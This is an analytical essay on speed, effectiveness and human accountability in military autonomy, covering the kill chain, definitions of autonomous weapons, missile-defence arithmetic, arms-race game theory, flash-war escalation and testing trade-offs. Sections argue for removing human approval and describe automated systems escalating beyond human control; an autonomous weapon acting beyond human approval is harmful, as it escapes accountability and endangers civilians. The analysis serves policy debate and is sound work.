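# Speed, effectiveness and human accountability in military autonomy

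## What speed, effectiveness and accountability mean in the use of weapons

Military autonomy is the use of machines to do military work that people once did themselves, from steering a vehicle to choosing what to shoot at. Most of the debate is about targeting, which means finding something to attack, establishing what it is and applying force to it. Machines have done some of this for decades. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the United States fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and a shipborne close-in weapon in the 1980s, and that both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of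 the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, militaries usually use such weapons against missiles, radars or warships, away from civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC also sees armed forces moving away from that pattern, towards more kinds of target, swarms of drones and artificial intelligence (AI) in the choice of targets.

A ship's crew wants a gun that fires before the missile arrives. Courts, parliaments and the families of the dead want to know who decided to fire and on what grounds, but nobody can give those grounds if there was no time for anyone to decide. How far these demands conflict depends on what people mean by speed, effectiveness and accountability, each of which has several meanings.

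### From detection to damage assessment

The United States Air Force breaks an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain. The wording dates from a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, the service's chief of staff, predicted that it would soon be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* applies the sequence to targets that nobody had planned for that day, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher.

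The attack on the launcher begins when a drone's camera or radar picks up a vehicle (find). Someone has chosen where to send the drone, but nobody has decided anything about the vehicle yet. Analysts then work out exactly where the vehicle is and what it is (fix). The Air Force separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it is about to do. A mistaken identification tends to carry through the rest of the process, because later checks start from it. Sensors follow the vehicle as it moves (track), and someone has to notice if it stops beside a block of flats.

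The main decision comes at the fourth step (target). Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to any civilians nearby, and check that the location is accurate, that the strike still serves the commander's objectives and that the rules of engagement allow it. The commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the power, then approves or refuses the strike. Once the crew fires (engage), people can at most call off the strike. An operator can steer some missiles away in the last seconds, but nobody can recall an artillery shell. At the last step (assess), analysts study images and other reports to learn what the weapon hit. If it hit the wrong truck, this information comes too late for the people inside, but it may help prevent another mistake and will be the starting point for any inquiry.

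Most air strikes follow a slower path. Staff take 72 to 96 hours to prepare an air tasking order, which covers about 24 hours of flying, and they usually have five such orders at various stages. In the targeting course guide of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commander's decision is a separate phase between the analysis of available weapons and the planning of the mission. After the joint commander has approved the missions, authority to engage passes down to the crews. For the unexpected launcher, the whole process may have to finish in minutes, so the U.S. Air Force advises commanders to run the steps at the same time, without changing their substance. Even ordinary human targeting gains speed partly because people make some judgements earlier. The Air Force recommends settling objectives, priorities and rules before any target appears, because this cuts the delay between sensor and shooter.

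### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the loop

With an autonomous weapon, a person makes that judgement even earlier. The Pentagon applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the standard definition. According to the ICRC, a person switches the weapon on, and it fires when its sensor readings of heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need AI. A landmine fits the description, but a missile that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target a person has already picked,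 does not.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. The best-known example is the American military's Maven Smart System, which U.S. Central Command used during Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Horowitz and Kahn place such software in the targeting process, one stage before the use of any weapon. People decide whether to go ahead and pass the targets to operators, whose weapons may or may not be autonomous. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* also lists decision-support software and weapons as separate military uses of AI. This distinction establishes who has the formal power to decide, but how much checking that person does is a question of fact and varies with the workload.

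People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. In the Vietnam War, for example, people chose which bridges to attack, and precision-guided bombs steered themselves onto them. With a human on the loop, the weapon can engage by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, as with Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun for shooting down missiles. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the engagement, as with a landmine once soldiers have laid it and left.

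The boundary between the last two categories is not sharp. *Warfare (2026)*, a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, classifies Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out of the loop because a human's ability to monitor and react falls so far short of the machine's. The ICRC calls close-in weapons of the same kind human-supervised because the user can cancel or suspend an attack. Both descriptions are accurate. The supervisor of a Phalanx can switch it off when a friendly aircraft approaches, and so controls when the gun may fire, but people react too slowly to veto a single burst.

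### The dispute over the definition

How a state defines autonomous weapons determines which weapons its rules on them cover. Lundgren and Wood contrast the standard view, shared by the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon, with "demanding" views that require more than selecting and engaging targets. Britain used to take a demanding view. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Phalanx would not meet that test, nor would almost any other weapon in service. The ministry has since softened the wording.

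Taddeo and Blanchard proposed another demanding definition in 2022, under which the weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that this makes such weapons illegal by definition, since no state could adequately test a weapon that alters its own programming in the field. This objection goes too far, because the wording they quote says only that such a weapon "may" also be able to change its own rules. Their objection to the standard view is stronger. They point out that it groups together landmines, anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors and, read literally, even includes a propaganda chatbot. They propose a plain base definition to which lawyers or engineers add whatever a given purpose needs, such as the type of target or the degree of supervision.

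Horowitz and Kahn reach a similar conclusion from a policy perspective. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it, and they argue that imprecise terms cause real disputes. They write that the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly over the difference between Anthropic's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems".

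Diplomats have disputed the same issues in Geneva, under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. A draft from December 2025, the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), also required the components to be "functionally integrated" and specified that a system still fits the description when a human sets the parameters of the target.

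The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" alters the meaning, though the chair of the talks held that it did not. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can differ from one strike to the next. Under the agreed wording, people may not be able to tell in advance which combination will count as an autonomous weapon. Sari adds that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review that states must give new weapons. The point also applies to decision-support software, since a force could connect the same program to a human approver one day and directly to a launcher the next.

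In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC defended the draft wording as workable and asked states not to narrow it. The wording is not currently binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November 2026 the convention's member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

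### Reaction, tempo and fielding

People who call a weapon fast may mean that it reacts quickly, that the force using it operates at a high tempo, or that it entered service quickly.

Reaction speed is the time between a threat's appearance and the defender's shot. For an incoming missile, this is a matter of seconds, and the attacker determines how long the defender has. The Patriot and Phalanx systems are designed to respond in that time.

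Tempo is the number of targets a force strikes in a day. It depends on the whole kill chain, including identification, validation and approval, which take people's time. A force can therefore raise its tempo without autonomous weapons, by using software to nominate targets faster than analysts could. How soon a force must strike depends on the target. A launcher on a truck may drive off within minutes, but a bunker stays in place, so a commander can choose whether to strike twenty bunkers or a hundred in a day.

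Fielding speed is the time from design to service, measured in months or years. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. Such reforms may save time by cutting duplicated paperwork, without reducing accountability. They may also save time by cutting testing or reviews, such as the two rounds of senior approval that the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires for many autonomous weapons. The total time saved does not show whether the cuts were to paperwork, testing or reviews.

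A weapon can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another. Phalanx reacts in seconds, but it has been in service since the 1980s, so its use today is not a case of rushed fielding. A landmine is autonomous but may lie in place for years before it detonates.

### Hits and results

The simplest measure of effectiveness is the hit rate, the share of shots that hit what the weapon aimed at. It is easy to count, but it doesn't measure whether the weapon aimed at the right thing. It covers only the end of the ICRC's list of what an autonomous weapon's performance depends on: whether the target profile describes a genuine military objective, whether the sensor reads the scene correctly, whether the software and fuse work, and whether the strike lands where it should.

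A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a force attacks 100 vehicles that it believes are missile launchers, hits 95 per cent of them, and has misidentified one in five. It destroys 76 launchers and 19 other vehicles. The force then doubles its tempo, which leaves analysts less time for each vehicle, and the share misidentified rises to two in five. In 200 attacks it destroys 114 launchers and 76 other vehicles. The hit rate is still 95 per cent, but the force has destroyed half as many launchers again and four times as many wrong vehicles, which may have had families inside. Whether it has become more effective depends on the value of the extra launchers and the weight given to the errors.

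Even destroying the launchers matters only if it changes what the enemy can do. The U.S. Air Force warns its planners that staff caught up in the daily rhythm of strikes can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". Effectiveness in the fuller sense means progress towards the military aim, taking into account mistakes and harm to civilians. This is much harder to measure, because assessment lags behind the strikes and nobody can observe how the war would have gone without them. Test-range results are a weak substitute because in war the enemy hacks, jams and deceives. For this reason, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

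### Legal duties and the people who answer for them

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on anyone who conducts an attack. Distinction requires directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. Separately, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

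People must make these assessments, and must make them early when the weapon is autonomous. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander has to judge in advance every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period of its use. Lawyers differ on when an attack begins, but some advance judgement seems unavoidable if nobody will check the target again before the weapon fires. Such judgement is feasible for a warship, which remains a lawful target from hour to hour. It is harder for a truck that carries troops in the morning but may carry refugees in the afternoon, or for a soldier, who can surrender within seconds. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to forbid autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature. In August 2026 it complained that the Geneva draft did neither.

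Accountability means that a named person or state must explain a use of force and can face consequences for it. It comes in several kinds, with different standards of proof.

| Kind | Who answers | To whom | What the accuser must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An individual | A national or international court | A war crime, and a guilty state of mind |
| Disciplinary | A member of the armed forces | A superior or a military tribunal | A breach of orders, rules of engagement or duty |
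| State | A government | An injured state or an international court | A breach of international law by the state's forces, whether or not any individual is guilty |
| Political | Ministers and senior commanders | Parliament, press and voters | No fixed standard |

The table does not include the machine because humanitarian law places its obligations on states and individuals, as the news site ThePrint noted in its coverage of the Geneva talks. At those talks, Russia and the United States argued that existing law suffices, while others wanted new rules to close supposed gaps. Such gaps are most likely in criminal accountability, because a weapon has no guilty mind and its user may not have foreseen what it would do. Some philosophers and lawyers call the result a responsibility gap. Gaps are less likely in state accountability, because a government can owe an explanation and compensation for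 a strike even if no individual committed a crime.

The timing of scrutiny matters as much as its kind. Before the use of force, officials can test and review a weapon, refuse to field it, or restrict where and for how long it may operate. During the attack, an operator can watch and intervene. Afterwards, investigators can establish what happened, and courts, superiors or voters can impose consequences. Strictly speaking, only this last stage is accountability, because nobody can answer for a strike that has not happened. But an inquiry needs a person to question and a record to examine, and both come from the earlier stages. The Geneva draft therefore included requirements that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots goes further and holds that accountability is possible only where people have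 meaningful control over the weapon, which would mean that a log and a signature are not enough.

A gun that fires within seconds leaves its operator no time to judge the shot, even if its designers spent ten years testing it. A hurried purchase reduces the time for testing but not the operator's time to decide. When strikes come at a high tempo, every formal approval may remain in place while approvers have less time to review each strike and investigators have more strikes to examine afterwards. Whether speed conflicts with accountability therefore depends on the kind of speed and the kind of accountability.

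## The case that weapons must act faster than people can approve

An operator facing an incoming missile may have no time to judge each shot, so those who favour faster weapons conclude that the weapon should not have to wait for approval. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in remarks on a new technology strategy (Fortune, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports examples he gave on a podcast in March 2026. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to shoot at. Michael thought an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because it would take place in space against an object already attacking. He also described soldiers asleep on a base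 protected by a laser that shoots down drones by itself, and asked who could oppose that.

The missile example comes from Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield with some of its weapons in orbit. Michael told Pirate Wires that it would be impractical to station people in space to see, target and hit a missile in 90 seconds. AI might also have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon that suits the trajectory.

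Advocates of speed also want autonomy for weapons whose radio links an enemy has jammed, and for forces whose enemy makes decisions faster than they do. These arguments rest on different facts, and both are weaker than the argument from missile defence, which depends largely on arithmetic.

### How many missiles one person can clear

Sea-skimming missiles fly so low that the curve of the Earth hides them from a warship's radar until they are close. If the radar is about 20 metres above the water and the missile is flying at a height of four or five metres, the missile appears at about 27 km. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in 90 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 32 seconds.

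If many missiles appear at once and one operator needs ten seconds to look at each and approve a shot, the operator can approve shots at nine of the slower missiles or three of the faster ones before impact. Those numbers are too high, because the interceptor also needs time to launch and reach its target. Setting aside 20 seconds for this reduces them to seven slower missiles or one faster one.

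| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from appearance to impact | 90 s | about 32 s |
| Missiles one operator clears, ignoring interceptor flight | 9 | 3 |
| Missiles one operator clears, with 20 s set aside | 7 | 1 |
| Missiles three operators clear, with 20 s set aside | 21 | 3 |
| Time to spare after one approval for the whole salvo, with 20 s set aside | 60 s | about 2 s |

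Adding operators helps against the slower missiles, because two people could approve shots at all twelve in a salvo. Against the faster missiles, the ship would need twelve people, each making one decision, and they would have to divide the targets among themselves without losing a second. Better displays might halve the approval time to five seconds, but one operator could still approve shots at only two of the faster missiles.

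If the operator approves the response to the whole salvo at once, approval time no longer limits how many missiles the ship can engage. The operator spends ten seconds deciding that the ship is under attack, and the computer then assigns an interceptor to each missile. This leaves just enough time even in the fast case. However, the operator now judges only whether an attack is under way and no longer checks each object. If an airliner is among the twelve radar tracks, the approval covers it too, unless someone has already told the software to ignore aircraft at that height. Responsibility for that check now lies with the engineers who set the criteria and the commander who chose to use them. A crew facing a large, fast salvo therefore cannot approve every shot, but it can still decide whether to defend the ship and within what limits.

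### Why defensive weapons have automatic modes

Armed forces accepted this trade-off long ago. By 2015, at least 30 countries had deployed defences with human-supervised autonomous modes, according to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. These included Patriot and Aegis, the radar and missile system on American destroyers and cruisers. Crews turn on this mode when they expect an attack.

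Autonomous missile defense is easier to accept than an autonomous attack for several reasons. A crew that insists on approving each shot may die before it finishes. The targets are machines, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship just above the waves. The weapon also protects one place, where its operators are present. When the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed their pilots, the operators could at least reach the system and disable it before it hit others.

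United States policy follows similar reasoning. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* lists the senior officials who review these weapons under the Pentagon's directive, once before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the undersecretary for research in the first and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second. The directive exempts from these reviews operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases, and those that defend vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board. Such attacks come too fast or in too great a number for people to approve each response. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests, and they must break off or request further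 operator input if they cannot finish within the time and area the commander intended.

The exemption has grown. The Department of Defense wrote it in 2012 for weapons that defend "manned" installations and platforms, and ruled out selecting people as targets. The 2023 version added weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again only against equipment. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The original justification is weaker for such a robot, since no crew will die while it waits for permission. A robot can also walk into enemy territory and defend itself there, which may be hard to distinguish from attacking.

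Even some officers have thought the rules were stricter than this. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said he was "simply wrong". The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks also stresses. People who argue that American weapons must be free to fire without approval are therefore asking for something that current policy already permits, though in most cases it requires more signatures.

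### Weapons out of radio contact

Human approval also requires a working communications link. A remotely controlled drone sends pictures to its operator and receives commands, and an enemy can break this exchange by jamming either signal. The drone can then turn back, crash, fly on to a preselected point, or find a target by itself. If every engagement needs approval at the moment of firing, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. War on the Rocks makes this argument about the Indo-Pacific, where American forces expect they may have to fight without reliable communications. Even without jamming, radio works badly under water, so an undersea weapon may be out of touch for most of its mission.

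In these cases, distance or interference prevents communication, and the decision may not be urgent. An underwater vehicle that has waited outside a harbour for a week could wait another ten minutes for an answer, but extra operators would not help because they could not reach it. A person has to make the decision before the weapon loses contact, either by choosing a particular target for it to home in on or by authorising a type of target within a given area and period. Choosing a particular target keeps a person's judgement close to the strike, but works only if someone can already see the target.

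The Pentagon's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to choose new targets by themselves if communications failed. A drone designed to keep choosing new targets after it lost contact had to go through review as an autonomous weapon.

Jamming also weakens the case for letting such weapons act without approval. A software "kill switch" works only while the link does, as Defense One points out, so the interference that prevents approval also prevents a recall. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure. The weapon is therefore more likely to make a mistake just when nobody can correct it. This matters more for a weapon that targets trucks on a road, where there will be many civilians, than for one that targets submarines in the open ocean, where there will be few.

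### An enemy who decides faster

The broadest version of the case concerns whole armies. At a conference in London in March 2025, Major General Rupert Jones, a retired British officer, said of command that "you're racing your adversary to make better, quicker decisions than they can". He thought an enemy who decides faster will probably gain the momentum, even if the decisions are imperfect. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* quotes Keith Dear, who runs an AI centre at the technology company Fujitsu, as saying that expecting a human in the loop as warfare accelerates is "a choice to lose". Dear also argued that if a machine beats soldiers on tests of identification, necessity and proportionality, it becomes unethical not to delegate the decision to it.

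Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the technology is not good enough for lethal use. She added that militaries buy such systems to move people further out of the loop, which is hard to reconcile with promises of meaningful human control. Dear's moral argument does depend on a condition that nobody has shown to hold in war, where the enemy tries to make the machine fail.

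Jones's race also differs from the ship's 32 seconds because a strike on a fixed building seldom needs a decision in seconds. If a force wants to hit 100 buildings in a day and an officer spends ten minutes checking each, the checks take about 17 hours, or one shift for three officers. If each check takes an hour, the force needs 13 officers. Trained staff are scarce and the force may lose some momentum by waiting, but the buildings will still be there. A force that needs more strikes per day therefore has reason to hire more reviewers, or give them better tools, before it considers doing without them.

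Michael and Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was using, disagreed largely about how far the missile example extends. He says that Anthropic offered exceptions to its ban on fully autonomous weapons, first for the hypersonic missile and then for a drone swarm, and that he refused because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. There are conflicting accounts of an earlier exchange. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that, according to people familiar with the administration, the company's chief executive told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during a missile attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view say that it offered an exception for missile defence. If Michael's account is right, the two sides agreed about missile defence and disagreed about everything else, where Anthropic held that current systems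 "are simply not reliable enough". Michael has a point that nobody can list every future weapon, but the Pentagon's own directive avoids that difficulty by exempting circumstances defined by urgency, numbers and type of target.

### When a race makes sense

Even those who would prefer to keep human approval may give it up for fear that a rival will. Defense One suggested in 2015 that some governments might want autonomous weapons partly because they believed potential adversaries might get them. Michael points to China. Henry Gates of Helsing, a defence AI company, says Britain must move fast to keep up with "other nefarious actors" and to have a say in the rules.

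A simple game shows when this fear justifies removing approval. Two rival states each decide whether their attack drones need a person's approval to fire. If both keep approval, each scores 0. If only one removes it, that state gains either 4 points or 1, depending on how much speed helps in an attack, and the other loses 4. Removing approval also causes accidents, such as a strike on the wrong ship. A state that removes approval alone loses 2 points to accidents. If both remove it, neither is faster, and each loses 3 points to accidents because their machines may also react to one another.

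| What happens | A state's score if speed gains 4 | A state's score if speed gains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 0 | 0 |
| It removes approval and its rival keeps it | +2 | −1 |
| It keeps approval and its rival removes it | −4 | −4 |
| Both remove approval | −3 | −3 |

If the gain from speed is 4, each state does better by removing human approval, whatever the other does. It scores 2 instead of 0 against a rival that keeps approval, and −3 instead of −4 against a rival that removes it. Both therefore remove approval and score −3, although both would have scored 0 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep approval does not help, because each side gains by breaking it. Only a penalty for cheating, or the prospect of later retaliation, would change the choice.

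If speed gains a state only 1, the state does best to keep approval when it is sure its rival will, since 0 is better than −1. With these numbers, it should keep approval if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. This is an assurance game, in which both sides want the same outcome and only have to convince each other that they will keep approval.

More generally, a state gains by moving first if the advantage of speed outweighs the harm from its own accidents. It gains by following a rival if being slower would harm it more than the accidents that occur when both are fast. The numbers here are invented, and the real ones will differ from weapon to weapon. An automatic gun on a warship does almost no harm to a rival that doesn't attack, so one navy's gun gives other navies little reason to let their attack drones strike without human approval.

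Assurance may be hard to obtain. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recommends confidence-building measures such as the dialogue, shared norms and limited agreements that Cold War rivals used to avoid accidental conflict. He cites the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons. He also suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about deployments of autonomous systems. Such measures suit the assurance game much better than the prisoner's dilemma. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count launchers, but an outsider cannot easily see whether a drone's software is set to wait for approval, and a government could change that setting on the first day of a war.

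Countries are already competing to build drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a planned American command for autonomous warfare should reach initial capability by October 2027. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly while "winning the cost exchange". This competition need not lead countries to remove human approval, because a country can compete on price and numbers while still requiring a person to approve each strike.

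### Escalation by accident

The game's result also depends heavily on the loss from accidents when both sides are fast. If that loss rises from 3 points to 5, a state does better to keep approval even against a rival that has removed it. Critics of machine speed think the real loss could be far higher, because two fast systems might start a war that neither government chose.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who helped to write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares a possible "flash war" between such weapons to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. That day an automated sale of shares interacted with high-frequency trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. In a flash war, one side's drones might jam a radar that has locked on to them, the other side's defences might treat the jamming as the start of an attack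 and fire, and the drones might fire back. Each program could work as its designers intended, and testing either one alone might not reveal the danger.

Dear also cites the stock market as evidence that people can leave very fast decisions to computers. But after the 2010 crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices plunge. Defense One proposes "human circuit breakers" for weapons, meaning people who can stop a system that starts to fail. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but no authority can do the same to two armies, and the side that stops first may fear that the other will continue. Military circuit breakers would therefore need some of the same assurance about the other side that human approval needs.

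The evidence from wargames is limited and mixed. Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and every side had autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed their forces' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The team concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says that the game changed once the first humans died, and that the machines escalated in ways people "couldn't manage". A single exploratory game can show a possible path to war but not how likely it is, and the machines' behaviour in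 this one depended on assumptions about weapons that did not yet exist.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises talk of flash wars as untested and describes a 2023 experiment. Researchers randomly divided 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, into two groups that faced the same crisis with a fictional nuclear rival. Only one group knew how much AI the rival used. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' choices. Over 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves.

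This is weak evidence against a flash war. Twenty-nine players are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and no fast machines interacted, because people made every decision and the rival followed a script. The experiment does suggest that experienced officials try to slow a crisis when they have time. The group that did not know the rival's capabilities also wanted each side to understand the other's AI better, which fits the assurance game.

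Those who favour speed can reasonably reply that a fast machine can also give people more time. Horowitz argues that software which recognises a missile launch sooner leaves leaders longer to consider their response. He adds that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to control escalation themselves, so both have reasons to avoid automating decisions that could start a nuclear war. Tired and angry people make fatal mistakes too. But he warns that fear of a very quick defeat could push a nuclear state to let local commanders launch, or to launch on the first warning. He finds logical arguments for both positions and no empirical evidence that settles the matter.

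His reply supports fast detection more than it supports firing without approval. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A slower case occurred in the spring of 2026, according to a CNN report based on four anonymous sources and summarised in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relates that an American analyst used a language model to prepare a report which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials found the error shortly before the operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026). No autonomous weapon was involved, and human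 supervision did not prevent the false report, but there was time to check it because a ship takes days to cross a sea.

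## The case that a weapon must be fielded to be effective, even with less oversight

A gun that can fire within two seconds can't protect a base that hasn't received it. Hegseth wrote in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), that adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year. He added that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale".

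The case for accepting less oversight rests on deployability, meaning whether a force can field a system in time, in numbers and under real conditions such as jamming. Tests, approvals and restrictions on use delay a system or narrow what troops may do with it, and a system still under review protects nobody. Proponents conclude that a government that wants effective weapons must give up some accountability.

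### What it costs to wait

An unfielded weapon protects nobody, but troops usually have something else in the meantime, such as an older gun or a human analyst, so the harm from waiting depends on how much better the new system is. At a base with hostile drones overhead and nothing that can shoot them down, several people may die because of the delay. At a headquarters where analysts already rank targets by hand, a new program may be better or worse than the analysts, and nobody knows which until someone has tried it. A drone that loses its way whenever the enemy jams it protects nobody either. Testers find such faults, so a government that skips the tests may receive a large stock of weapons on schedule and be unable to use them.

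Test results go out of date, which is a good reason to field weapons quickly. When Hegseth announced a new command for drone warfare in September 2026, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the enemy changes its jamming every month, a year of trials against the old jamming is of little use, and short, frequent tests suit such a war better than one long test.

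Reviews cause delay, though much of the delay may involve no scrutiny. Suppose an approval takes 26 weeks, with three spent testing the weapon and 23 spent waiting for someone to read the file. Halving the wait would save more than eleven weeks without reducing safety, while dropping the test would save only three and leave the force not knowing how the weapon behaves. Other delays have nothing to do with oversight. Vincent mentions "severe technical and structural bottlenecks" in the Pentagon's effort to buy cheap drones in bulk, and abolishing a safety board would not help a factory that cannot build enough of them.

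Restrictions on use deliberately narrow a weapon's role. A rule that a gun may fire only at objects flying below 300 metres spares most airliners and some hostile drones. Effectiveness includes mistakes as well as hits, so the rule may make the gun more or less effective, depending on how many drones fly above that height and how many airliners pass.

Even when a test takes valuable time, a government doesn't have to give up accountability. It can hire more testers, or send the weapon first to places where a mistake would do little harm. If an official waives a test and the weapon then shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators still know who signed the waiver, but they have no test report to show what the official could have known. The official can then plausibly reply that nobody foresaw the accident.

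Still, a delay can sometimes do more harm than the test prevents, and simple arithmetic shows when.

### What a test costs and saves

Suppose a force carries out 100 engagements a month, and five go wrong when people make the decisions. The developers of a machine believe it will err in only three. If they are mistaken, it will err in twelve. The force can field the machine at once, never field it, or keep people in charge during a three-month test and field it only if it passes.

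Over a year, people make 60 errors, a good machine makes 36, and a bad one makes 144. If the force tests first, people make 15 errors during the three months of the test. A good machine then adds 27 in the remaining nine months, for a total of 42. A bad machine fails the test, so people carry on and the total is 60. If the machine has a 30 per cent chance of being bad, the expected number of errors from fielding it at once is 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 144, or about 68.

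| Errors in a year | Machine is good | Machine is bad | Expected, 30% chance it is bad | Expected, 5% chance it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field at once | 36 | 144 | 68 | 41 |
| Test for three months first | 42 | 60 | 47 | 43 |
| Never field | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Field at once, withdraw after a month if bad | 36 | 67 | 45 | 38 |

If a machine has a 30 per cent chance of being bad, testing it first leads to 21 fewer errors than fielding it at once and keeping it all year. Fielding it at once is then even worse than never fielding it, because a machine with that chance of being bad errs on average in 5.7 engagements out of 100. If the chance is 5 per cent, fielding it at once is slightly better than testing it first.

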